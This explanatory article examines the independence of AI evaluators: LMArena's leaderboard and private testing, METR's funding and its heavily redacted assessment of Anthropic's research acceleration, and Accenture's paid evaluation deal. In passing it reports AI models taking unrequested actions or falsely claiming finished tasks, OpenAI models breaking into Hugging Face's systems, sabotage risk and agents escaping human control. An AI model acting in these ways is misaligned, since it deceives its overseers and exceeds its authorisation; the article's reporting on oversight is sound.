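Every score contains some luck, because it depends on which users happened to vote and what they asked. A developer that tests several variants and publishes the highest score is partly selecting for good luck.

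Suppose a developer submits identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and each test usually lands within 20 points of the truth (a standard deviation of 10 points). The average score of the luckiest copy rises with the number of copies:

| Identical copies tested | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 1,220 |

A competitor that submits a better model once, with a true score of 1,210, will get 1,210 on average. But it will usually rank below the developer that tested 27 copies of a worse model, even though every vote was honest and Arena calculated every score correctly.

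The advantage fades if the winning copy keeps collecting votes, because only its old votes were lucky. Once it has as many new votes as old ones, the average excess falls from 20 points to 10. With nine times as many new votes as old ones, it falls to 2.

Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the higher of two scores is exploiting that noise.

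### How large the effect is

The two sides disagree most about how much testing multiple variants raises a developer's best score. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 variants raised it by about 50 points, though a summary box in the same paper still says about 100 points from 10 variants. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

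A rough calculation suggests that LMArena is about right about how much luck alone can raise a score. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. Picking the best of 20 variants would gain 50 points only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. Most of that spread would have to come from real differences between the variants.

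Variants often do differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, both serious candidates for release. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may also be luck, but a developer that picks the second version has probably picked one that Arena's users like better. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply that only some developers knew they could test several variants and choose among them, and that the version Arena's users prefer may not be better at anything else. Here the two sides disagree mainly about whether a ranking is fair when some developers get many more attempts than others, and less about statistics.

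### Who gets the users' data

Private testing also gives developers more data. Testing three variants instead of one raised Cohere's share of Arena's prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for one from Reka.

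Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones because some prompts recur. In the researchers' sample, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared verbatim in January. To estimate how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training material came from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site, the copy with no Arena data beat a Llama model 23.5% of the time, while the copy with 70% Arena data won 49.9% of the time. The 70% copy scored slightly lower on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, with 65.9% compared with 66.5% for the copy with no Arena data.

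LMArena disputes that the experiment is informative about Chatbot Arena, because another AI model judged the ArenaHard answers instead of human voters. The objection has some force, although Arena's organisers published ArenaHard themselves and its results closely track the human ranking. The experiment is good evidence that the data could help a developer climb the leaderboard, but not that any company trained on it. Singh and colleagues infer from the stakes that companies probably did. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and concludes from their findings that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, but neither the data shares nor the training experiment tested persuasiveness.

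Part of the dispute over data is about definitions. LMArena says the researchers put the share of open models at 8.8% when the true share is 40.9%. The paper's 8.9% figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's number.

### Was private testing a secret?

Singh and colleagues call private testing of several variants an "unstated policy". LMArena answers that its rules on unreleased models have been public since March 2024, that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that larger companies submit more because they build more. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Cohere says it had never submitted private variants before those used in this research.

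In the same reply, LMArena promised that a future version of its policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants, which implies that the existing version didn't. Private testing was publicly known, but a small lab reading the rules could easily have missed that it could enter ten versions and publish one.

### From a university project to a $3.1 billion company

A company on the leaderboard helped fund Chatbot Arena while it was still an academic project. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists early donations and grants from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Together and Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google. When LMArena announced in April 2025 that it was forming a company, it said that it hadn't fully worked out the business model but knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations.

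LMArena raised $100 million the following month, and in September it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. In *AI Evaluations*, the company promised to test every model by the same method, keep the leaderboard free, and rank all released models "regardless of any commercial interest". It offers flexible pricing to non-profit institutions and makers of open-weight models.

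Arena has grown very fast since then. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company was worth $1.7 billion in January 2026, when its annualised revenue (its current pace projected over a year) was $30 million. By October it was worth $3.1 billion. Annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) attributes that revenue to the paid evaluation service. Felicis says that the world's leading model developers use the service, so Arena now ranks its own customers. The revenue figures don't separate those developers from other businesses, so they don't show how much Arena would lose if one of those developers stopped using the service.

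According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena also has a new alignment leaderboard, which ranks models on whether they take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary results, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena said in its funding announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to check AI's behaviour in real use, and that it is taking on this role.

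### What Arena changed

The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, date from April 2026 and address some of the criticism. Arena now keeps a public list of the models it has retired from battles. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing, although only 47 were officially retired. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. LMArena had first proposed to do this only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel. The final rule is broader, but it no longer gives the number of new votes required. The rules also state that every developer may test multiple variants.

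Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every variant and to cap private tests, perhaps at three at a time. Arena adopted neither change, although these two would have done most to stop developers from choosing among their scores. It still gives the results for unreleased models only to the developer, which can withdraw a model partway through, and only system capacity limits the number of private tests. A developer can't withdraw a released model, because Arena won't stop that test once it begins.

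Arena can still show new and leading models more often than others. It says it reweights the votes so that this doesn't bias the scores, but reweighting doesn't even out the data that developers receive. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one. Arena gives developers the conversations from battles that test unreleased models to help them improve their models.

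### Advantages and motives

There is strong evidence that some developers had more private tests and data, and LMArena disputes the size and fairness of these advantages more than their existence. It is harder to establish why Arena allowed them. Its explanations are plausible, since users like to try the best models and big companies have more of them to test. Singh and colleagues suggest that the problems may have built up gradually through design choices and concessions to large providers. OpenAI's privileged access to FrontierMath came from a contract, but nobody has produced an agreement in which Arena traded better treatment for models or money.

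Fees from the paid service can't explain the practices that Singh and colleagues documented, because Arena launched the service about six months later. The fees could affect what Arena does now. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, reports that Arena's revenue rises with the number of battles, votes and prompts that its customers use. If that usage includes tests of unreleased models, a cap of three variants would reduce Arena's income, which gives Arena a reason to prefer the present rules. This isn't evidence that Arena keeps those rules for the money, and Arena was already defending unlimited testing before it had anything to sell.

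Arena also has reason to resist the developers it ranks. Businesses pay it partly for help choosing between models, and a ranking that favoured its biggest customers would be of little use to them. It has publicly criticised a major developer at least once. In April 2025, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It released more than 2,000 of the battles for inspection and added the public version of the model. Developers that preview a model on the leaderboard must now confirm in writing that they intend to release the same model.

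The suspected bias could arise without anyone at Arena softening a finding. A program calculates the scores from the votes, so an outsider couldn't detect the bias by comparing a draft with the published version. The outsider would need to know how many variants the developer tried, which is why Singh and colleagues had to spend three months asking anonymous models for their names. The researchers recommended that developers disclose the number. If Arena printed it beside each score, readers could make a rough allowance for luck without developers having to reveal anything about the models they decided not to release.

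## METR: no cash from developers, but free tokens and negotiated access

Unlike Arena, which sells its services to companies it ranks, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) refuses money from the companies it evaluates. The nonprofit, based in Berkeley, California, began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation at the end of 2023. Its staff study whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Much of that work requires models, data and interviews that only the developers can provide, so METR is a fair test of how much independence an evaluator gains by refusing fees.

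### Who pays for METR

Almost all of METR's income comes from donations. On its website, METR thanks the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, for its first large-scale support. It also names foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. The donor list doesn't include amounts, so readers can't tell whether METR could afford to lose its largest donor.

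METR can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations that those employees direct. In an earlier forum post, its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as it excluded senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

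Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The stricter rule should keep METR from taking any of that money while they work at Anthropic, but it covers employees, not shareholders, and apparently not former employees. METR also receives grants from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. An employee who gives to such a fund without choosing the recipient may not count as directing a donation to METR.

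### METR's warnings about its own work

METR has at times tried to lower people's expectations of it. It did its first pilot evaluations under non-disclosure agreements and said that it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. It later published a clarification because some people believed that it officially oversaw all the leading developers and would speak up if it saw something seriously wrong. METR worried that this belief would give the companies credibility they hadn't earned. It also thought that developers' reluctance to share access was a bigger obstacle than limits on its own capacity or expertise.

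Access improved in 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR thought this review came much closer to the kind of scrutiny it wanted, but said its practices at the time wouldn't hold up against a developer that was trying to game the review. This limitation is important because the reviewers were relying on material that Anthropic had chosen and prepared.

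### The case against METR's independence

In September 2026 Dario Amodei named METR as an example of the kind of evaluator that developers should embed. Four days later, the newsletter writer Gyges rejected the idea in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. In November the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticised evaluators as a group in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). Bak-Coleman describes a field in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all of them.

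METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Under its policy, staff record the full details of any potential conflict among the people working on a risk assessment, and what those people contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read those details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman quotes this test and suggests that METR and its peers would fail it if they applied it to their funding as well as their staff. The test is sensible, but METR has to guess how an outsider would react, and people are bad at guessing how a colleague they trust looks to a stranger.

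The free tokens METR receives from developers are clearly worth money. METR calls them "significant" but doesn't say how much they are worth, and it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes said several labs provided free access even when METR wasn't evaluating anything for them. METR's statement that it has never accepted funding from AI companies is therefore true only if free tokens for general use don't count as funding.

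Even so, the tokens probably no longer give developers much leverage. A hypothetical token bill of $5 million would be about 7% of the commitments METR raised in six months. If a developer stopped providing free tokens, METR could presumably pay such a bill and keep studying any model sold to the public. Publishing the tokens' retail value would let readers check this.

The evidence is better on social ties, because METR acknowledges them. Gyges quotes its disclosure that some staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks the wording understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered conflicted, and Gyges suspects that METR would have to recuse itself by that standard.

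That comparison shows that the disclosure omits which staff have these ties and whether they worked on the report in question. Most readers would worry much more about an assessor whose partner ran the team under review than about one with old college friends in another department. METR's policy has staff record such details, but readers of the general statement can't tell the two cases apart.

Job prospects can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Barnes noted that high pay at AI companies made it harder for METR to recruit, which also means that an evaluator can probably earn more by joining the company under evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who is offered a job at four times his salary in the middle of an evaluation. The evaluator writes a favourable report because he fears that a harsh one would lose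 him the job and any future invitation. Rules about donations don't address this conflict, which is worse than having once worked at the company because the evaluator still has something to lose. People involved in the AI Evaluator Forum, to which METR belongs, responded to Bak-Coleman's first essay by pointing him to the Forum's independence standard, but he thinks the standard doesn't cover pending job offers at all.

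Bak-Coleman's evidence about METR's staff in particular is weaker. He names Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was a founding adviser at Transluce. But Transluce is another evaluator, so this shows a tie between evaluators, not between METR and a developer. His example of someone who moved from a developer to an evaluator is Page Hedley, who once worked at OpenAI and now runs Guidelight, a separate organisation from METR.

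Some of the donor money traces back to Anthropic's investors. When Anthropic announced its first funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as a participant. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations METR lists among its sources of support, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, another METR funder. METR discloses both sources but doesn't mention the investments alongside them. Oddly, its rule would require it to refuse a small donation from a junior Anthropic engineer but allows it to take a large grant that originates with an early shareholder.

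Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and their investors' charities funded the environmental inspectors. Most would be suspicious, and he is right that public trust depends partly on appearances. The analogy is weaker as evidence of actual bias. A donor with shares in Anthropic loses money if a report damages the company, but a donor who pays for research on losing control of AI presumably also wants to hear about the danger. Neither Bak-Coleman nor Gyges cites a report that METR softened for a donor.

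METR has no good reply to Gyges on access, because no donor can replace a developer's permission. But METR has been willing to risk that permission. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the argument about the risks of automating AI research in Anthropic's February report, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had cited, partly for its sample size and the framing of its questions, and concluded that the survey provided little information about the overall level of risk. By August, Anthropic had allowed METR to carry out a much deeper investigation, so the bad review did not end METR's access in this case. This one case can't show what Anthropic would do after a finding that threatened a major product launch.

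### The terms Anthropic set in October

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace in its offices. Anthropic said that it can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

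A day earlier, METR had published its own approach to risk assessments, which includes the right to tell readers about redactions. The developer therefore can't hide that evidence is missing, though readers still don't see it.

The old terms were much weaker. Five days after the announcement, METR published a short review that it had agreed to write before the change. As Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose, Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing at all. Their review and the large assessment that followed in November make an instructive pair:

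| | Review of 20 October | Assessment of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and documents, plus staff interviews |
| Could Anthropic veto publication? | Yes | No, under the October terms |
| What could it redact? | Any part of the review | Any non-public information |
| What did it redact? | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

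Anthropic removed nothing from METR's October review, although it had the power to remove everything, but it removed a great deal from a later report after giving up its veto. This is probably because the October review contained few secrets, since METR had read only one document to write it. A contract without a veto can therefore lead to a report that is harder for readers to check, if it also gives the evaluator more sensitive material.

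The table also shows that the redactions were too extensive to be called "narrow", even if they had a narrow purpose. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a right to redact any non-public information covers nearly the whole investigation.

The new terms didn't address Gyges's main objection, that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Bank examiners, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, get their authority from the government, so a bank that dislikes their findings can't dismiss them. Dropping METR after such a public commitment would hurt Anthropic's reputation, which gives METR some protection, but only as long as people keep following the arrangement.

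The team's size limits it as well. METR lists about 25 technical staff. If it placed six people in each of four companies, it would have almost nobody left for other work. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, made a different point in comments that EconoTimes took from TechCrunch. She said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. (Anthropic says it is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation work.)

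### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR had been working at Anthropic for two months when the company announced the new terms. The work began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, and finished on 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. That is roughly 28 weeks of one person's work, a reasonable amount for a single research question. Amodei also promised checks on whether the company keeps all of its safety commitments, and the same amount of work would cover little of that.

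METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI doing the company's research. This matters for safety because AI systems that speed up AI research could produce more capable successors faster than people can test them. METR had what it described as unprecedented access, including figures on the computing power used in different kinds of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

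METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Such an index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, so that researchers can track progress even as models outgrow individual tests. METR compared how fast the score had risen before and after October 2025:

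| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other reasonable choices of method | Between 1.1 and 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The first two rows suggest a clear acceleration, while the last two are also consistent with a modest one. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the speed-up look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the judgment to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

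METR is even less certain about the cause. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On the simplest reading, the pace has doubled, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, and Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

In this case METR's staff seem to have expected less than they found, although some people suspect that evaluators who fear AI will tend to find danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who works at METR, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was mainly surprised that others were surprised, noting that Anthropic itself had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier.

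### What Anthropic had told the public in August

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed what Anthropic had written in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

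METR had also read the private version of the August report, and found that the public version understated the acceleration. According to Brinsa's comparison of the two, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it seemed "plausible" that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators was at 1.97 times the old pace.

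The figure was 1.97, so "less than two" was defensible if read literally, but it left readers with the wrong impression. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The sentence would be a clear example of shading if an outside evaluator had written it to please Anthropic, but the company wrote it in its own report. The public learned of it because an evaluator had seen both versions.

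Anthropic also left the comparison in, although the terms allowed it to redact the private wording as non-public information and doing so would have spared the company some embarrassment. This is better evidence of good faith than a general promise not to interfere, but outsiders don't know whether Anthropic redacted other embarrassing passages.

Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended filing for its stock market listing, it said it based this on its expectations and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its policy counts either an observed or an expected speed-up, so Anthropic accepted that it had met the threshold without accepting that its August models had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, had gone further than her colleagues'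 review. After reading the assessment and the policy, it looked to her as though Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### Whether the findings hurt Anthropic

The November reports are evidence of METR's independence only to the extent that Anthropic would have preferred different ones. The headline was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026) put that contrast in the first sentence of their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic did not immediately reply to their request for comment.

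But they also noted that Anthropic was planning to go public later that month, in what could be the largest share offering ever. Such a company has less to fear from a report that its products are improving twice as fast as before. The finding also supported Amodei's argument, since he had named this kind of acceleration as his first concern in September and has since called for a legal speed limit on it. Anthropic now says it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic could therefore have published the same headline.

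METR's criticism of the August report is better evidence, because Anthropic gained nothing from it. So is the May review, which found the company's reasoning inadequate. Both suggest that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic by criticizing its arguments. But METR did not disagree with the company's conclusion in August that the risk of catastrophe was low, so it has not yet had to publish the finding that would hurt Anthropic most, that an Anthropic model is too dangerous to keep using.

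### The evidence readers could not see

METR put its statement about the redactions at the top of the assessment. Further down, it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and it described some of the redactions where they occurred. It says these descriptions cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It also admits that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted removed.

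This is about as open as an evaluator can be about evidence it isn't allowed to show. Readers know roughly where evidence is missing, but not whether it would persuade them.

Readers have much more public evidence for the estimate of the current pace than for the conclusion about whether the acceleration will continue. The AECI figures support the estimate, although they depend on Anthropic's own scores for models that nobody else can test, and Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone don't clearly show a faster trend. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would keep the acceleration from continuing, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR's conclusion about the future is arguably the more important one, since it affects how much time governments have to respond.

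Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the hidden case is stronger than the one it could publish. He may be right, but METR is more cautious, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. When evidence is ambiguous, the evaluator's judgment matters more, and so do its ties to the developer. If METR had leaned slightly towards Anthropic's interpretation, readers could not tell from the public version.

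Heavy redaction isn't typical of METR's work. Its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents escaping human control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The November assessment covered how a leading developer does its research and how well that research is going, which is more valuable information to competitors.

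In late November the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 4 December. White (2026) wrote that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. She refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted material. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

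The explanation that METR printed in November mentioned only the risk of helping other developers, but White's letter also cites commercial sensitivity. A technique that speeds up AI research is dangerous to spread if Anthropic is right about the risks, and it is also worth a lot of money to Anthropic while nobody else has it. Anthropic would want to hide it for either reason, so the redactions reveal little about its motives.

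The letter is less persuasive on why nobody else can check the work. Anthropic had already shown secrets to a few people at METR who promised to keep them, which is different from publishing them. White doesn't explain why a committee, or a government body that handles classified material, couldn't read the evidence on similar terms. Mowshowitz, who would accept the redactions if the alternative were no report, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows.

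### Cotra's argument for public evidence

Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher giving her own views rather than METR's, explained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why this kind of secrecy is harmful. She doubts that outsiders can "verify" or "audit" much yet, because an auditor needs a precise claim and an accepted way to test it. AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too vague for that, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine its developers. She argues that people first need far more concrete evidence, which outside investigators can help produce.

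Cotra concludes from this that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers will have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying about what it saw, but they shouldn't also have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. She expects three benefits. Companies would learn enough about each other's safety practices to copy and test them. Scientists who don't profit from AI could join the argument about standards. Outsiders could tell good evaluators from bad ones, which would make it much harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

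Cotra's example is METR's investigation of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR published its methods, though not its prompts or code, and Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. That was not true of the November assessment. She had allowed for redactions to protect intellectual property, but probably not for the loss of most of the best evidence.

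Anthropic's defence conflicts with the first benefit on Cotra's list. She wants evidence to reach other developers, whereas Anthropic redacted the report to prevent that. Each has a point, because they have different kinds of information in mind. The world becomes safer when competitors copy a better way to monitor AI agents, but it may become less safe when they copy a better way to automate research.

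The distinction doesn't justify every redaction, however. An evaluator can sometimes publish evidence of how much a method speeds up research without publishing instructions for using it, as METR did with the AECI figures. Only someone who has read the unredacted report could judge how much more of the evidence METR could have published this way, and Anthropic currently decides who can read it.

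## Accenture: an evaluator paid by Anthropic

Unlike METR, Accenture takes fees from Anthropic. It is a consulting company that helps businesses and governments install and use software. After Amodei pledged to embed evaluators, Accenture was the first one Anthropic named, and it was already selling its clients help with Claude.

### What the two companies agreed

Anthropic announced the arrangement on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will evaluate models, red-team them (deliberately attack them to find weaknesses), assess their alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend), and test their safeguards.

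Accenture recently bought Faculty. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported in January that the British start-up had about 400 staff and worked closely with the UK government. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Group Faculty In Billion Dollar Deal* put the price at about $1 billion. Under the deal, Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, was to become Accenture's chief technology officer, a job that presumably gives him some responsibility for the company's use of Claude.

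Anthropic wrote in September that embedded evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's". They would observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk to staff directly. But under the terms Anthropic announced in October, its paid evaluator, Accenture, can see and publish less than METR, which Anthropic doesn't pay. Accenture's access may expand as its team grows.

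The money attracted the most attention. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reported that each company was committing at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says only that each company "expects to invest" that much in "building capacity in this area", and an expectation is easier to abandon than a commitment.

Capacity could mean staff, training, software or computing power, and Anthropic doesn't break the figure down. If the companies spent all $2 billion on people, and each cost an assumed $500,000 a year, they could employ 800 evaluators for five years. Even a fraction of that number would far exceed METR's technical staff of about 25 and make Accenture's team one of the largest in the field.

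Half of the $2 billion is Accenture's own money, so the total isn't an evaluation fee. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much of its half will go to Accenture. The evaluation fee, the conditions under which Anthropic could end the contract, and the exact terms on which Accenture may publish are also undisclosed. These details matter more for independence than the total does. Accenture could be blunt without risking its income if Anthropic had to keep paying for five years whatever Accenture found, but the five-year figure offers no protection if Anthropic can cancel at a month's notice.

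Accenture is also under less obvious pressure to earn back its own billion-dollar investment. It is building an evaluation business and will want other AI developers as customers. Its shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement, which suggests investors saw a commercial opportunity. Laws that require yearly audits, such as Illinois's SB 315, should enlarge this market. But as long as developers choose their own auditors, Accenture could lose customers before it has recovered the money if it becomes known for harsh reports. A reputation for weak reports could also hurt it if regulators or insurers start to care who signed them.

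### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

The two companies had worked together for at least two and a half years before the evaluation agreement. Accenture (2024) announced in March 2024 that it would train more than 1,400 engineers to specialise in Anthropic's models on Amazon's cloud service, so that they could help clients use the models.

The relationship grew much larger on 9 December 2025, when Anthropic (2025) announced a multi-year partnership with Accenture. The companies formed a joint unit, the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture would also make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, available to tens of thousands of its developers. Amodei called this "our largest ever deployment" (quoted in BNN Bloomberg, 2025). The companies also planned joint products for banks, health care and the public sector,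 where compliance and data rules had slowed AI adoption.

TechCrunch's *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership* reports that Accenture confirmed this deal runs for three years but wouldn't discuss the price. If the term began with the announcement, it ends in December 2028, a little over two years into the five-year evaluation plan. Accenture would then be negotiating a new commercial deal with Anthropic while evaluating its models.

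In March 2026 Accenture launched Cyber.AI, a security product built on Claude. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted that Accenture had already installed Cyber.AI across its own systems, where it protected 1,600 applications and more than 500,000 APIs. With the product, security scans that had taken three to five days took less than an hour.

Accenture is therefore a customer of Anthropic, a partner that brings it other customers, and the maker of a product that runs on Anthropic's model. On its website, Accenture offers clients "a ready-made bench of Claude experts" and promises they can move to full-scale deployment "with less risk". Faculty's evaluators could find that Claude is riskier than those clients think.

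### Why the other business may matter more than the fee

If Anthropic retaliated for a harsh report, Accenture could lose much more than its evaluation fee. Anthropic could favour another consulting company or offer worse terms when the partnership comes up for renewal.

Accenture could also lose money by publishing an unfavorable finding even if Anthropic didn't retaliate. If it published evidence that Claude sometimes ignores its instructions when it works inside a company's systems, some clients would postpone their Claude projects, and many of those projects would be Accenture's. METR doesn't have this problem, because it loses no sales when businesses stop buying Claude.

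Suppose Accenture makes $20 million a year in profit from evaluating Anthropic and $200 million from its other Claude business, and is deciding whether to publish a damaging finding in full. These figures are invented to show how the costs might compare.

| What could happen | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ends the evaluation work | 20% chance of losing $20 million | $4 million |
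| Anthropic favours another partner | 5% chance of losing $50 million | $2.5 million |
| Clients postpone Claude projects | 5% of $200 million | $10 million |
| **Total** | | **$16.5 million** |

The evaluation work accounts for only about a quarter of the expected loss. If a neutral body paid Accenture's fee and guaranteed it, the other three quarters of the pressure would remain. Neither company has published the real figures, which could be very different, but the fee would be the main source of pressure only if it were unusually large or the Claude business unusually small.

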